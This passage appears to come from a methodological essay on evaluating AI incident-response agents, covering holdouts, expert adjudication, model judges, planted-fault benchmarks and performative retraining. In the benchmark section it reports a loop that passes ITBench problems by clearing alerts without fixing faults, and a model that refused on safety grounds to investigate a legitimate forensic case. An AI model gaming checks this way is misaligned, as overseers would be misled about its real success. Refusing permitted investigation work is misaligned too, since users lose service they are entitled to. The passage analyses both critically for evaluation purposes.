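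One published example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy that doctors can help prevent with aspirin. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, one method puts the best holdout at 10,271 women, or 2.6%, with a 90% confidence interval from 8,103 to 12,438. Another puts it at 13,313. The expected numbers of cases are almost the same, 8,172 and 8,164, so the exact size hardly matters near the optimum. These figures illustrate the method and should not guide practice. The learning curve comes from synthetic data, and the published formula appears to assume that aspirin cuts the risk by 63%, although the cited trial found a reduction of about 37%.

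The same reasoning can help an organisation choose between an agent and its human responders. Suppose it expects 12,000 incidents, and either the agent or the responders are five percentage points more accurate, but nobody knows which. Each failure takes up 20 hours, and each held-out incident takes three extra hours to investigate and adjudicate. In 15% of incidents, one is right and the other is wrong. After the holdout, whichever did better handles the remaining incidents.

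| Incidents held out | Cost of the holdout, in hours | Chance of choosing the worse side | Expected total cost, in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 150 | 18% | 2,280 |
| 100 | 300 | 10% | 1,450 |
| 200 | 600 | 3% | 990 |
| 300 | 900 | 1% | 1,040 |
| 470 | 1,410 | 0.2% | 1,440 |

The best holdout size is about 230 incidents, roughly half the number needed for a conventional significance test. That test guards against declaring a difference when the agent and the human responders perform equally well, but in that case choosing either does no harm. Holding out 100 incidents instead of 200 adds 460 hours, while holding out 300 adds only 50. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also advise erring on the large side, because losses can rise quickly when the holdout is too small.

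Organisations often shrink a random sample once it has become routine. *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, shows that the IRS randomly audited about 45,000 returns for 2001, between 12,500 and 14,200 a year for most years of the programme that followed, and about 4,000 for 2017. Smaller samples make estimates less precise, especially for subgroups. The number of audited returns claiming a tax credit for low earners fell from more than 2,500 to under 500, which would more than double the margin of error for that group.

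Since the 2019 tax year, the IRS has used AI to choose some of these returns. One sample of 1,500 gives every return some chance of selection, and another, usually of 2,500, concentrates on returns where an audit is likely to change the tax owed substantially. The second sample may find more unpaid tax per audit, but only the first can represent all taxpayers on its own. GAO found that the IRS had not fully documented how its models select returns. An organisation that lets an agent help choose the holdout needs that documentation, because it cannot calculate the weights without the selection probabilities.

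Choosing the held-out incidents at random doesn't ensure that humans diagnose them correctly, so the diagnoses still need adjudication. The IRS similarly adjusts its audit results for errors that its examiners probably missed, which raises the estimate of underreported individual income tax from $145 billion to $278 billion a year.

### Whether it is fair to withhold the agent

The obvious objection is that customers whose incidents fall in the holdout may get worse service so that the organisation can learn. Random lending did cause harm at Monedo, where about 1,300 of 1,967 random loans went bad, some 530 more than at the usual rate. An unaffordable loan hurts the borrower as well as the lender.

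Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that withholding a useful risk score seems ethically doubtful, but argue that without a holdout the score would become less accurate for everyone, while a holdout limits the harm to a small group. This argument assumes that the score helps patients. They also acknowledge that in some settings it is unacceptable for even one patient to go without a score, so clinicians there have to use a less accurate one.

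The usual defense of a holdout for an incident agent is that nobody yet knows whether the agent or the human responders serve customers better. If the responders do, customers in a 10% holdout get the better service, and the other 90% bear the risk of an untested agent. Algorithmic tools do not always help. In the Dane County trial, for example, seeing the risk scores did not significantly improve the judge's decisions.

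This reply is persuasive only where the organisation really is uncertain. It may already know that the agent restarts a failed server within a minute at night, while an engineer needs fifteen minutes to wake up and log in. Randomly assigning such incidents to engineers would cause a known delay to answer a settled question, so it is better to exclude them from the trial and limit the conclusions to the incidents that remain. The uncertainty also shrinks as results arrive, so the organisation should decide before the trial when it will check them and how large a difference would end the trial. It should also decide then which emergencies allow a responder to call in the agent.

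A holdout is also a burden on the engineers, who still have to wake up for incidents that the agent could have handled. But those incidents keep them in practice, and the organisation will need their skills if the agent fails.

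## Establishing what happened when no human investigated

With a 10% holdout, the agent still handles the other 90% of incidents. When it fixes one of these while the on-call engineer is asleep, the error rate falls and the ticket closes, but nobody has checked the cause recorded in the ticket.

In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) measured how often a fix works despite a wrong diagnosis. They planted 90 faults in live test systems and had each agent submit a diagnosis before trying a fix. When the diagnosis was wrong, the fix still worked in 22% to 62% of cases, depending on the agent and on whether unrelated disturbances were present. Their figures imply that 16% to 36% of all successful fixes followed a wrong diagnosis. Sometimes the agent matched a familiar symptom to a standard remedy without understanding the fault. In other cases it noticed that the failure persisted and tried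 new explanations until something worked, so it may have identified the right cause by the end. An agent should therefore state the cause again after the fix.

Customer feedback and merged fixes cover too few incidents to establish what happened when no human investigated. The four other sources of evidence differ in cost, delay and bias.

| Source | Cost | Delay | Main source of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
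| Adjudicating a random sample | Hours of skilled work per incident | Days | Lost evidence and hints of the agent's answer |
| Later events | Little beyond record-keeping | Weeks to years | Many mistakes never come to light |
| Model judges | Very low per incident | Minutes | Convincing but wrong accounts pass |
| Planted faults | High to build, low to reuse | None | Real faults may be different |

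Adjudication comes closest to an unbiased estimate for real incidents, and it can also show how far to trust later events and model judges.

### Adjudicating a random sample

The evaluator draws a random sample of all incidents the agent closed alone, and experienced engineers investigate each sampled incident. The draw should come after the incident closes, so that the agent can't handle sampled incidents differently, but soon after, because logs expire. Software can copy the logs, settings and recent changes for each sampled incident on the same day, even if an engineer doesn't look at them for two weeks.

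Adjudicators can often infer the agent's diagnosis from its actions, even when the diagnosis itself is hidden. An engineer who sees that someone rolled back the payments release at 02:10 will suspect that release. One solution is to show the adjudicator only the evidence from before the agent's first change, ask for a cause, and then reveal the rest and ask again. The second answer may well be better, because the adjudicator then knows whether the errors stopped after the rollback. Keeping both answers shows how much the agent's actions influenced the verdict.

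Some causes will remain unknown, and adjudicators need to be able to say so, or they will guess. It also helps to record whether the evidence had expired, the evidence fitted several explanations, or the adjudicator ran out of time. Better record-keeping would preserve more evidence, and a larger budget would give adjudicators more time. Suppose adjudicators review 200 incidents and find the agent right in 150, wrong in 20 and impossible to judge in 30. Dropping the 30 gives an accuracy of 88%. But the agent's true accuracy on all 200 could be from 75% to 90%, and since unclear incidents tend to be hard ones, 88% is probably too high.

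Two adjudicators should independently review some of the same incidents, and the evaluator should report their agreement corrected for chance. Suppose both say the agent was right in 76 of 100 incidents, both say it was wrong in 10, and they disagree on the other 14, with each saying it was right in 7 of those. They agree on 86% of incidents, but each says the agent was right in 83%, so they would agree on 72% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is only 0.50. Disagreement at this level often means that the scoring rule is vague, for instance about whether "the database was overloaded" counts as a cause or a symptom.

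*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler et al., 2025) illustrates what careful adjudication involves. Many patients in a coma after cardiac arrest die because doctors expect no recovery and withdraw life support, so nobody learns whether they would have woken. The researchers recruited 38 experts to review 1,431 patients who had died this way, or from organ failure or another arrest. Groups of three or four experts saw each case by video conference and questioned the presenter. Each expert then independently estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital alive if treatment had continued, choosing one of seven categories from "no chance" to "more likely than not". The reviews took 1,032 expert-hours, or about 43 minutes of expert time per patient. Adjudicating an incident would probably take longer, because engineers have to search for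 the evidence themselves.

The experts often disagreed. In 48% of cases, some put the chance of recovery below 1% and others put it at 1% or more. In 19%, their answers were at least three categories apart. Yet each expert was consistent. When Elmer and colleagues presented 34 of the cases again at least a year later, without saying they were repeats, the median change in the answers was zero. With only one expert per case, the answers would have looked far more reliable than they were.

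The researchers also mixed in 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing how their cases ended. No expert gave any of them less than a 25% chance of recovery. An evaluator can copy this check by mixing in incidents whose cause is already certain. The study had no similar test with patients who had turned out badly, so it could not show whether the experts were too optimistic about patients who had no chance of recovery. The experts also knew that all the other patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic. Experts from the hospital that had treated the patients gave lower estimates than outsiders. They may have known more about local care or been reluctant to doubt their colleagues' decisions, which is a good reason to include adjudicators from outside the team that runs the agent.

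### Waiting for later events

Some mistakes become apparent without adjudication, because the failure returns, an engineer reverses the agent's fix, or investigators discover that an alert the agent closed as harmless was the start of a breach. The organisation already records most of these events, but somebody has to link them to the original ticket. They should be linked by symptoms rather than by recorded cause, because if the agent attributes the same memory leak to two different causes, the second failure will look like a new problem.

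Relying on later events leads to a form of verification bias. In medicine, researchers often confirm positive test results with a biopsy but check negative results only by following the patients to see whether they fall ill. Follow-up overlooks slow or mild disease, so the test appears to miss fewer cases than it does. An agent's misses are undercounted in the same way if people investigate the incidents it escalates and rely on later events to reveal its mistakes on the rest.

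Suppose an agent closes 1,000 incidents and gets the cause wrong in 200. Within 90 days, the failure returns in 80 of those 200. It also returns in 40 of the 800 incidents with a correct diagnosis, for example because the fix was incomplete. An evaluator who treats every recurrence as a wrong diagnosis and everything else as a correct one will report an accuracy of 88% instead of 80%. An adjudicated sample can correct this by showing how often failures return after wrong and right diagnoses, here 40% and 5%. If $w$ is the share of wrong diagnoses, then

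$$0.12 = 0.40\,w + 0.05\,(1-w),$$

which gives $w = 0.20$.

Recurrence rates may differ between the agent and human responders. An engineer woken twice in a week by the same leak will remember it, but an agent can restart the service every night without anyone noticing. A comparison therefore needs the same definition of recurrence and the same length of follow-up for both, because an incident that closed last week has had little time to recur.

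Later events can also be ambiguous. Engineers may reverse a correct fix because it costs too much, and a failure may not recur only because the company has retired the service. Evidence takes longest to appear in security, where intruders try to stay hidden. The breaches discovered within three months are probably the work of less skilled attackers, so an agent that misses only skilled ones could have an excellent record for years.

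Elmer and colleagues describe how missing outcomes can reinforce the beliefs that caused them to be missing. Doctors withdraw life support because they expect the patient to die, the death seems to confirm their judgement, and they become more confident about the next patient. Similarly, if an agent closes a certain kind of alert, nobody looks at those alerts, and no breach comes to light, an organisation's managers may take the clean record as a reason to let the agent close more of them.

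### Model judges

A language model can grade every investigation within minutes. Microsoft's *Track Incident Value* describes an "automated evaluation" that runs after each investigation by the Azure SRE Agent and gives it an Intent Met score from 1 (fails to address the core objective) to 5 (exceeds expectations). A language model probably does the scoring, though Microsoft does not say so.

The score is a poor guide to whether the agent found the true cause. A score of 4 requires the agent to have completed the task "with clear evidence of satisfaction", and none of the five definitions mentions a correct diagnosis. The dashboard average also combines incidents with scheduled jobs such as health checks and cost monitoring. If 100 incidents average 3.0 and 300 scheduled jobs average 4.6, the combined average is 4.2.

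Model judges are more reliable when they are given the correct answer. In SREGym, the judge compares the agent's diagnosis with the known cause by answering nine yes-or-no questions about whether the diagnosis names the right component, fault and extent of damage. Clark and colleagues had a human expert label 100 diagnoses, and their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with the expert on 95 (kappa 0.90). Two other models agreed with each other on 97 diagnoses but with the expert on only 85 and 88. Model judges can therefore agree with each other because they make the same mistakes.

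A judge in production has no answer key, so it has to decide whether the agent's account is correct using only that account and perhaps the logs the agent chose to quote. The kappa of 0.90 is weak evidence of how well a model would do at this harder task.

At Google, a model judge grades only an agent's reasoning and use of tools, while ordinary software checks the final action against a reference answer, according to Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues in *AI in SRE*. A proposal to "roll back" gets no credit unless it names the right program and version. Experts also review a varied sample of incidents, and Google uses their verdicts to calibrate software-generated labels. However, some of its human-verified labels come from on-call engineers who accept, edit or reject a machine-written suggestion as they finish an incident. This saves work, but the engineers see the machine's answer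 when they make that decision, and anchoring could lead them to accept a suggestion that is slightly wrong.

### Correcting a judge with human verdicts

Averaging a biased judge's verdicts gives a biased result, no matter how many incidents the judge grades. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) explain in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* that the usual confidence intervals are then also invalid. Prediction-powered inference removes the bias by using a small random sample of human verdicts.

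Let $f_i$ be 1 if the judge passes incident $i$ and 0 if not, and let $Y_i$ be the verdict human adjudicators would give. For every incident,

$$Y_i = f_i + (Y_i - f_i),$$

so the average human verdict equals the average judge verdict plus the average difference between them. The evaluator knows $f_i$ for all $N$ incidents and can estimate the average difference from a random sample $S$ of $n$ incidents that people have adjudicated:

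$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\in S}(Y_j - f_j).$$

The estimate is correct on average no matter how inaccurate the judge is, because the sample is random and the judge's errors appear in both terms with opposite signs.

Suppose the judge passes 92% of all incidents. In the random sample, it passes 93% and humans pass 85%. The corrected estimate is

$$92\% + (85\% - 93\%) = 84\%.$$

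The judge is eight points too lenient, so its 92% pass rate on the whole set gives a corrected estimate of 84%. This is one point below the humans' 85% on the sample because the judge passed slightly more of the sample than of the whole set, which suggests that the sample was a little easier.

How much the judge helps depends on how often it disagrees with people on individual incidents. If $d$ is the share on which they disagree, and the full set is much larger than the sample, the standard error is

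$$\sqrt{\frac{d-(0.93-0.85)^2}{n}}.$$

If the judge and the humans disagree on 10% of 200 adjudicated incidents, the margin of error is 4.2 points, compared with 4.9 points for the human verdicts alone. Reaching 4.2 points without the judge would take about 70 more adjudications. If they disagree on 23%, the margin grows to 6.6 points, and the evaluator would do better to ignore the judge. The break-even point here is about 13% disagreement. The evaluator can refine the estimate by multiplying the judge's verdicts in both terms by a weight between 0 and 1, which should be smaller the less closely those verdicts track the human ones.

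The correction makes the judge's average match the adjudicators' verdicts, so it keeps any mistakes the adjudicators make. It also corrects only the average. If a fifth of incidents are novel, a judge that is eight points too lenient overall could be 2.5 points too lenient on routine incidents and 30 on novel ones. Scoring the two types separately requires enough human verdicts on each. A new version of the agent also requires a new sample, because its explanations may be more persuasive and cause the judge to make more errors.

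Frauen and colleagues also work out which cases to send to people when the labelling budget is limited. As with a holdout, the evaluator can select some incidents more often than others and weight them to correct for this. But if people receive only the incidents where the judge's rating is uncertain, the rest have no chance of being selected.

### Planted faults with known causes

If the evaluator creates the fault, nobody has to investigate to learn its cause. Three recent benchmarks use this approach. SREGym breaks running services, and the agent has to diagnose and repair them. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a copy of a hacked computer's disk and the alerts from its security software, and the agent writes a report on the attack and a plan for cleaning up. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIABench, in which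 agents answer a series of questions about network traffic, memory dumps and malicious files from simulated attacks.

| Benchmark | Cases | Best published result | Newest models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| SREGym | 90 faults | 61% diagnosed and fixed | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 |
| SREGym-Lite | 17 faults | 100% diagnosed and fixed | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol |
| SecRespond | 10 computers | 79% for detection, 66% for planning | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 |
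| SIABench | 25 attacks | 8 solved completely | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 |

Most of the low scores come from older models. On SREGym-Lite, a smaller set of faults, the best published result for Claude Sonnet 5 is 45%. Rachleff and colleagues report that by October 2026, Cognition's Devin Oncall had solved all 17 faults with either Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. Cognition ran that evaluation itself, but a rival agent, CloudThinker, also reached 100% with GPT-6 Astra on the public leaderboard.

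An agent that solves all 17 faults could still have a true success rate near 80%, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 100%. An agent that solves 90% of such faults would get all 17 right about one time in six. Rerunning the same 17 faults would test whether the agent is consistent on them, but not how well it would do on others. To show with the same confidence that its success rate is at least 95%, an agent would have to solve 72 different faults without a failure. These calculations treat the faults as a random sample of the ones the agent will face, which they are not.

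An agent's score on SREGym depends heavily on which faults are included. Without added disturbances, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 diagnosed and fixed 66% of the 77 faults that were copied from earlier benchmarks or resembled those in them, but only 28% of the 13 new kinds, which included disk errors and overloads that sustain themselves after the original trigger has gone. Its overall score was 61% because most of the benchmark's faults were in the first group. If half of an organisation's incidents were of the new kinds, the same agent would score 47%. In every run of the disk-error problem, Claude Code and Stratus, a specialist agent, blamed the application's error handling and never proposed checking the disk.

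Planted faults can also be easier than real ones because of how researchers create them. Clark and colleagues point out that in two earlier benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, the program causing the fault runs where the agent can find and stop it. A loop that keeps restarting services can pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems by clearing the alert without removing the fault. SREGym hides the program and checks whether the system itself has recovered.

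Wang and colleagues modelled their selection of attacks on 372 real compromised computers to try to make it realistic. Only 30–40% of the attackers' actions triggered alerts, and the rest left traces that the agent had to look for. Across 23 models, detection scores averaged 75% for malicious files, processes and connections, but 59% for the mechanisms that let an attacker return after a clean-up. An agent working alone could therefore remove everything the alert pointed to, close the ticket and leave the attacker with a way back in.

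The leading SecRespond score also leaves out a failure. Claude Opus 4.7 refused on safety grounds to investigate one of the ten computers, and Wang and colleagues averaged its results over the other nine. Counting the refusal as zero would lower its detection score from 79% to 71%, below those of seven other models. The three models that graded the reports, including Opus 4.7, were also being tested.

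SIABench is a strict test because an agent must answer every question about an attack correctly to solve it. With about nine questions per attack, an agent that got 88% of individual questions right would solve only about a third of the attacks if its errors were independent. The attacks come from public training exercises with published solutions, so Jajodia and colleagues reworded the descriptions and renamed files to make memorised answers less useful. They also rewrote questions that gave away part of the answer, but an agent investigating a real incident wouldn't be given a list of questions at all.

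Their separate set of 135 alerts contains 55 real attacks, or 41%, a far higher share than most security teams see. If an agent caught 90% of real attacks and cleared 90% of false alarms, 86% of the alerts it flagged in this set would be real, compared with 16% in a set where only 2% of alerts were real. An organisation can avoid this by planting faults in a copy of its own service, in roughly the proportions in which they occur. It can use the same faults to test its adjudicators and its model judge.

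### Asking experts what would have happened

All four sources can help establish a cause, but none shows how an incident would have gone if someone else had handled it. For a single case, an expert's opinion may be the only evidence. The cardiac-arrest research shows which conclusions such opinions can support.

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the estimates that Elmer's team collected to evaluate models that predict recovery. Of the 2,497 patients, 1,068 had known outcomes. For the other 1,429, treatment decisions or further medical crises made it impossible to know whether the patient could have recovered, so Shen and colleagues compared the models' predictions with the average of the experts' estimates. They trained some models only on known outcomes, and others to match the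 experts' estimates too. The Brier score in the table is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

| Training of the model | AUROC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average distance from experts, hidden outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderate weight on the experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Strong weight on the experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

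For patients with hidden outcomes, the first model's predictions differed from the experts' estimates by an average of 41 percentage points. The model was trained on a group in which 68% recovered, while the experts thought most of the patients with hidden outcomes had very little chance of recovery. An evaluator who looked only at the AUROC would miss this gap and judge the three models equally good.

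The models that learned from the experts agreed with them more closely but predicted known outcomes poorly. Predicting a 68% chance of recovery for every patient with a known outcome would give a Brier score of 0.218, which is better than either model's score. Both models also gave extra weight to known bad outcomes, which lowered all their predicted chances of recovery. The strongly weighted model came close to the experts partly by giving nearly everyone a low chance, including patients who had recovered.

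The annotations can therefore show where a model disagrees with the experts, but not which is right. Shen and colleagues say that better agreement does not mean a model has recovered the true probabilities.

Expert opinion, if trusted, can also narrow the bounds on a result. In Elmer's study, 26% of patients had a good outcome. If every patient with a hidden outcome could have recovered, the figure would have been 86%. All the experts agreed that 518 of those patients had less than a 1% chance of recovery. Treating these 518 as certain not to recover lowers the upper bound from 86% to 64%.

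An evaluator could similarly ask several engineers how long an outage would have lasted without the agent, and report the range of their answers. But Elmer and colleagues warn that their experts had learned to judge such patients without finding out whether they were right. Engineers who no longer handle a certain kind of incident will also lack feedback on their judgments.

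## Repeating the evaluation after the agent has changed the work

Suppose an organisation has compared its agent with its engineers and found the agent slightly better. That result applies to the incidents, systems and people of one period, and the agent will change all of them. It restarts services that engineers would have repaired, so some faults return more often. Engineers see fewer routine incidents and get less practice. Each update to the agent draws on records that an earlier version helped to create. These are performative shifts, which are changes that deploying a system causes in the data used to evaluate it.

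### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues founded the theory of performative prediction in 2020. Its central object is the distribution map. If $\theta$ stands for a model's settings, $D(\theta)$ is the distribution of data that arises once somebody deploys the model with those settings. For an incident agent, the settings include its prompt, its escalation threshold and the archive of past incidents that it searches. Let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be the loss, or penalty for error, on a case $z$. Performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

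$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two goals. A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, so retraining on those data leaves it unchanged. An optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all possible models.

An invented example shows how they can differ. A model forecasts the chance that each of many similar services will fail in the coming week, and engineers do more preventive work when the forecast is higher. If the forecast is $\theta$, the true chance of failure is $0.3-0.5\theta$, and the loss is the squared error.

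| Forecast | True chance of failure | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.300 |
| 20% (stable) | 20% | 0.160 |
| 27.5% (optimal) | 16% | 0.149 |

The 20% forecast is stable because the failure rate is 20% when that forecast is used. The optimal forecast is too high, but it prompts more preventive work, which makes failures rarer and therefore easier to predict. Fewer failures are welcome here, but performative risk measures only prediction error, so a model that caused nearly every service to fail, and predicted those failures, would also score well.

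Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a model's stability is much easier to check than its optimality. An organisation can retrain the model on the data its deployment produced and see whether the model changes. To show that the model is optimal, the organisation would have to know how every alternative would have performed if it had been deployed.

### When repeated retraining settles down

If the organisation sets each week's forecast to the previous week's failure rate, starting from 0%, the forecasts run 30%, 15%, 22.5%, 18.75% and so on towards 20%. Each error is half the size of the one before. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable model in this way if

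$$\frac{\epsilon\beta}{\gamma} < 1.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the most that the data can move when the settings change by one unit, $\beta$ limits how much a change in the data alters the slope of the loss, and $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. A change to the model must affect the data weakly enough that the next retraining changes the model by less. In the example, $\epsilon$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ equals $\gamma$, so the ratio is 0.5.

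If engineers reacted twice as strongly, the ratio would be 1 and the forecasts would never settle. A 30% forecast would prompt enough work to prevent every failure. The next forecast would be 0%, the preventive work would stop, and 30% of services would fail again.

The theorem also requires a bowl-shaped loss, which large neural networks do not generally have, so it is only a rough guide for a language-model agent. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves that retraining can settle even when the model strongly influences the outcome, provided that part of the outcome does not depend on the model and the training penalises large predictions. Suppose an outcome equals 1 plus three times the prediction. Ordinary retraining gives predictions of 1, 4, 13 and so on without limit. With a penalty that divides each new prediction by six, the predictions approach one third. Across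 many cases, the final predictions are in the right proportion to one another but are the wrong size.

Hardt's proof requires that deployment not remove any kind of case from the data, though it can make some kinds rarer. This requirement is close to the positivity condition, and an agent violates both if it escalates only the incidents where its confidence is below a fixed level.

### Retraining on the incidents that people saw

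*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies what happens when a decision-maker learns the outcomes of only the cases it accepts. In the paper's simplest example, retraining goes wrong even though the population never changes.

There are two kinds of case, $x=-1$ (90% of the total) and $x=1$ (10%), and the true label is always 1. The model has a single setting $\theta$, which must lie between 0 and a maximum $B$. It gives label 1 a probability of $1/(1+e^{-\theta x})$ and accepts a case if $\theta x \ge 0$. With every label available, the average loss would be

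$$0.9\log(1+e^{\theta}) + 0.1\log(1+e^{-\theta}).$$

This rises with $\theta$, so the best setting is 0, which gives both kinds of case a probability of 50%. But a model with $\theta$ above 0 accepts only the cases with $x=1$. The loss on those cases is $\log(1+e^{-\theta})$, which falls as $\theta$ grows, so retraining moves the setting straight to $B$.

If $B$ is 5, the retrained model gives label 1 a 99.3% chance for the accepted cases and a 0.7% chance for the rejected ones. Its average loss is 0.007 on the labeled cases but 4.5 on all cases, compared with 0.69 for the best setting. Further retraining changes nothing, because the model keeps accepting the same cases.

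The example is deliberately crude. The model has no constant term, so it can't give both kinds of case a high probability. If it had a constant term, the accepted cases would leave the prediction for the rejected cases undetermined instead of pushing it in the wrong direction. A model that starts at exactly 0 also avoids this problem, because it accepts every case.

Suppose an incident agent has to predict when its own diagnosis would be wrong and a person is needed. It escalates the 10% of incidents that look unfamiliar, and engineers confirm that it needed help with every one. After retraining on those incidents, the agent is more confident that unfamiliar incidents need a person and that familiar ones do not. It is wrong about all the familiar ones, but its measured record is nearly perfect because only the escalated incidents are labelled.

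Adding the agent's own closed tickets to the training data would make this worse, because every incident the agent kept is recorded there as having needed no help. Evaluation labels that the agent helps write, as at Datadog, carry a milder form of the same risk. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) identify this as the worst case for learning from a sample, in which the sample confirms the model's predictions but the wider population contradicts them.

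Valdrighi and colleagues' remedy is to plan for the worst about the missing labels. Suppose the chance of label 1 for a rejected case lies somewhere between $l$ and $u$. The expected loss changes in a straight line with that chance, so it is highest at one end of the range. They replace the unknown loss with a smooth upper limit,

$$\ell(x,0,\theta)+\log\!\big(e^{l\Delta}+e^{u\Delta}\big),$$

where $\Delta$ is the loss if the label is 1 minus the loss if it is 0. Accepted cases keep their true loss. In the two-kind example, even with no knowledge of the rejected cases ($l=0$, $u=1$), retraining now gives a setting of about 0.11 instead of 5.

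The researchers prove that this method stays within a fixed distance of the stable model that complete labels would produce, but not that it converges. The distance is smaller when more cases have labels or when the range from $l$ to $u$ is narrower. To narrow the range, they assume that similar cases have similar chances. If a labelled kind of case has a 30% chance and the chance can change by at most 15 points per unit of difference, a case one unit away must have a chance between 15% and 45%. They cannot estimate that limit on the rate of change from the accepted cases alone, so in one experiment they estimated it from a few applicants accepted at random.

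In a lending simulation, 100,000 applicants applied in each of 400 rounds, and their credit scores rose or fell in response to the model. The worst-case method came closest to the model trained on complete labels, nearly matching its loss. Retraining on accepted applicants did worse, and a method that reused data from earlier rounds did no better than retraining. A doubly robust method diverged, possibly because a fixed threshold gives rejected applicants no chance of acceptance. The main tests assumed that the lender knew the similarity limit, which a real lender would not, but errors in the limit of up to 50% in either direction left the loss at 0.336.

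### Separating the agent's effects from outside drift

Incidents also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent, such as new releases, holiday traffic or a new method of attack. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine the two sources of change:

$$D_t(\theta) = (1-\alpha_t)\,D(\theta) + \alpha_t P_t.$$

At time $t$, a share $\alpha_t$ of the data comes from an outside distribution $P_t$ that the model does not affect. This multiplies the ratio in the convergence condition by $1-\alpha_t$. If the ratio would be 1.5 with no outside data, a constant half share of outside data lowers it to 0.75, and retraining converges. But if $P_t$ keeps changing, the stable model changes too, and retraining on the latest data always lags behind it. In a credit-scoring simulation, a larger outside share made retraining work better when $P_t$ was fixed and worse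 when it jumped at random.

An organisation rarely knows how large the outside share is, and it can't work out the agent's influence from a single series of results. Hardt shows that three successive models would be enough if there were no drift. In the forecasting example, the forecasts 30%, 15% and 22.5% change by −15 points and then by +7.5, and dividing the second change by the first recovers the feedback of −0.5. But if a faulty release raises the underlying failure rate from 30% to 35% before the last update, the third forecast becomes 27.5%, and the same calculation gives −0.83 instead of −0.5.

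A randomized holdout running alongside the agent removes most of this problem, because the new release affects the held-out incidents too. A hypothetical organisation deploys an agent on some of its services and leaves others to engineers.

| Share of causes correctly identified | Before deployment | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers, on services without the agent | 88% | 86% |
| Engineers, on held-out incidents where the agent works | 88% | 82% |
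| Agent, on the same services | – | 85% |

The agent is three points worse than last year's engineers but three points better than engineers working on the same services now. The second comparison is the right one for deciding who should handle next month's incidents.

But the holdout doesn't explain why engineers' scores fell six points where the agent works and only two elsewhere. The agent may have altered the shared system, for example by restarting services so often that small faults accumulate and become harder to tell apart. Held-out incidents would then include those harder faults too. The engineers may also be out of practice. Either effect lowers the human score and makes the agent look better by comparison.

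Comparison with the services without the agent shows the extra four points, as long as the two sets of services would otherwise have changed in the same way. That is doubtful if the organisation gave the agent its simplest services first. To find out whether the system has become harder to diagnose or the engineers have become worse at diagnosis, the organisation can ask them to diagnose the same kinds of planted fault in a test copy of the system before and after deployment. The test copy must stay unchanged, and no engineer should see the same fault twice. A fall in accuracy then suggests that the engineers have become worse at diagnosis.

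Keeping some services free of the agent is a burden, and an organisation will want to stop once the agent seems to work. Rodemann and colleagues describe this trade-off in general terms. In their analysis of German unemployment records, the guaranteed upper limit on a model's error rose as its predictions led more people to receive job training.

### When a successful model makes its successor look worse

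Hospitals have more experience with replacing a model whose predictions people already act on. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that warns of septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure during a severe infection. If doctors respond to a warning with fluids and drugs and prevent the shock, the warning looks like a false alarm, and the model appears to overestimate risk.

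Suppose a score puts 1,000 patients in a high-risk group, 30% of whom would need emergency admission, and another 1,000 in a low-risk group, 10% of whom would. Doctors treat the high-risk group and halve its admissions. This prevents 150 admissions, but the score's AUROC falls from 0.66 to 0.56 and its estimate for the high-risk group is now twice the observed rate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* finds that a drop in a model's ability to separate high-risk from low-risk patients can be a sign of benefit. Performance can also stay steady while patients are harmed, for example if doctors withhold treatment from those predicted to do badly.

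The problem grows when developers train a new score on these outcomes. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a drug that raises the risk of emergency admission. The first score reflects the danger, so doctors take patients off the drug. A second score, trained on the patients' original prescriptions and their later outcomes, would underestimate the danger. If it replaced the first, doctors might start prescribing the drug again.

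Liley and colleagues prove that repeated updates of this kind can settle on a score that predicts its own effect, or alternate between two values indefinitely. They also construct a case in which each update uses a better method but performs worse on the data it is used on, so managers might reject a real improvement. These are mathematical results with medical illustrations, not measurements from hospitals, but the situation does occur in practice. Scottish family doctors could already see version 3 of a score for emergency admissions when its developers were preparing version 4, and *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* discusses the risk that the doctors' responses to version 3 would affect the new version.

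An incident agent can cause the same problem when its successor is evaluated. Suppose the current version restarts any service whose memory use keeps climbing. A new version, running in shadow mode, correctly predicts that one of these services will crash. The restart prevents the crash, and the evaluator records a false alarm. Scoring the new version on whether there was a memory leak is fairer, because that was settled before the restart. To score its crash predictions, the evaluator needs incidents in which the current version did not intervene. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose a holdout for updating medical scores for this reason.

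### The human baseline also moves

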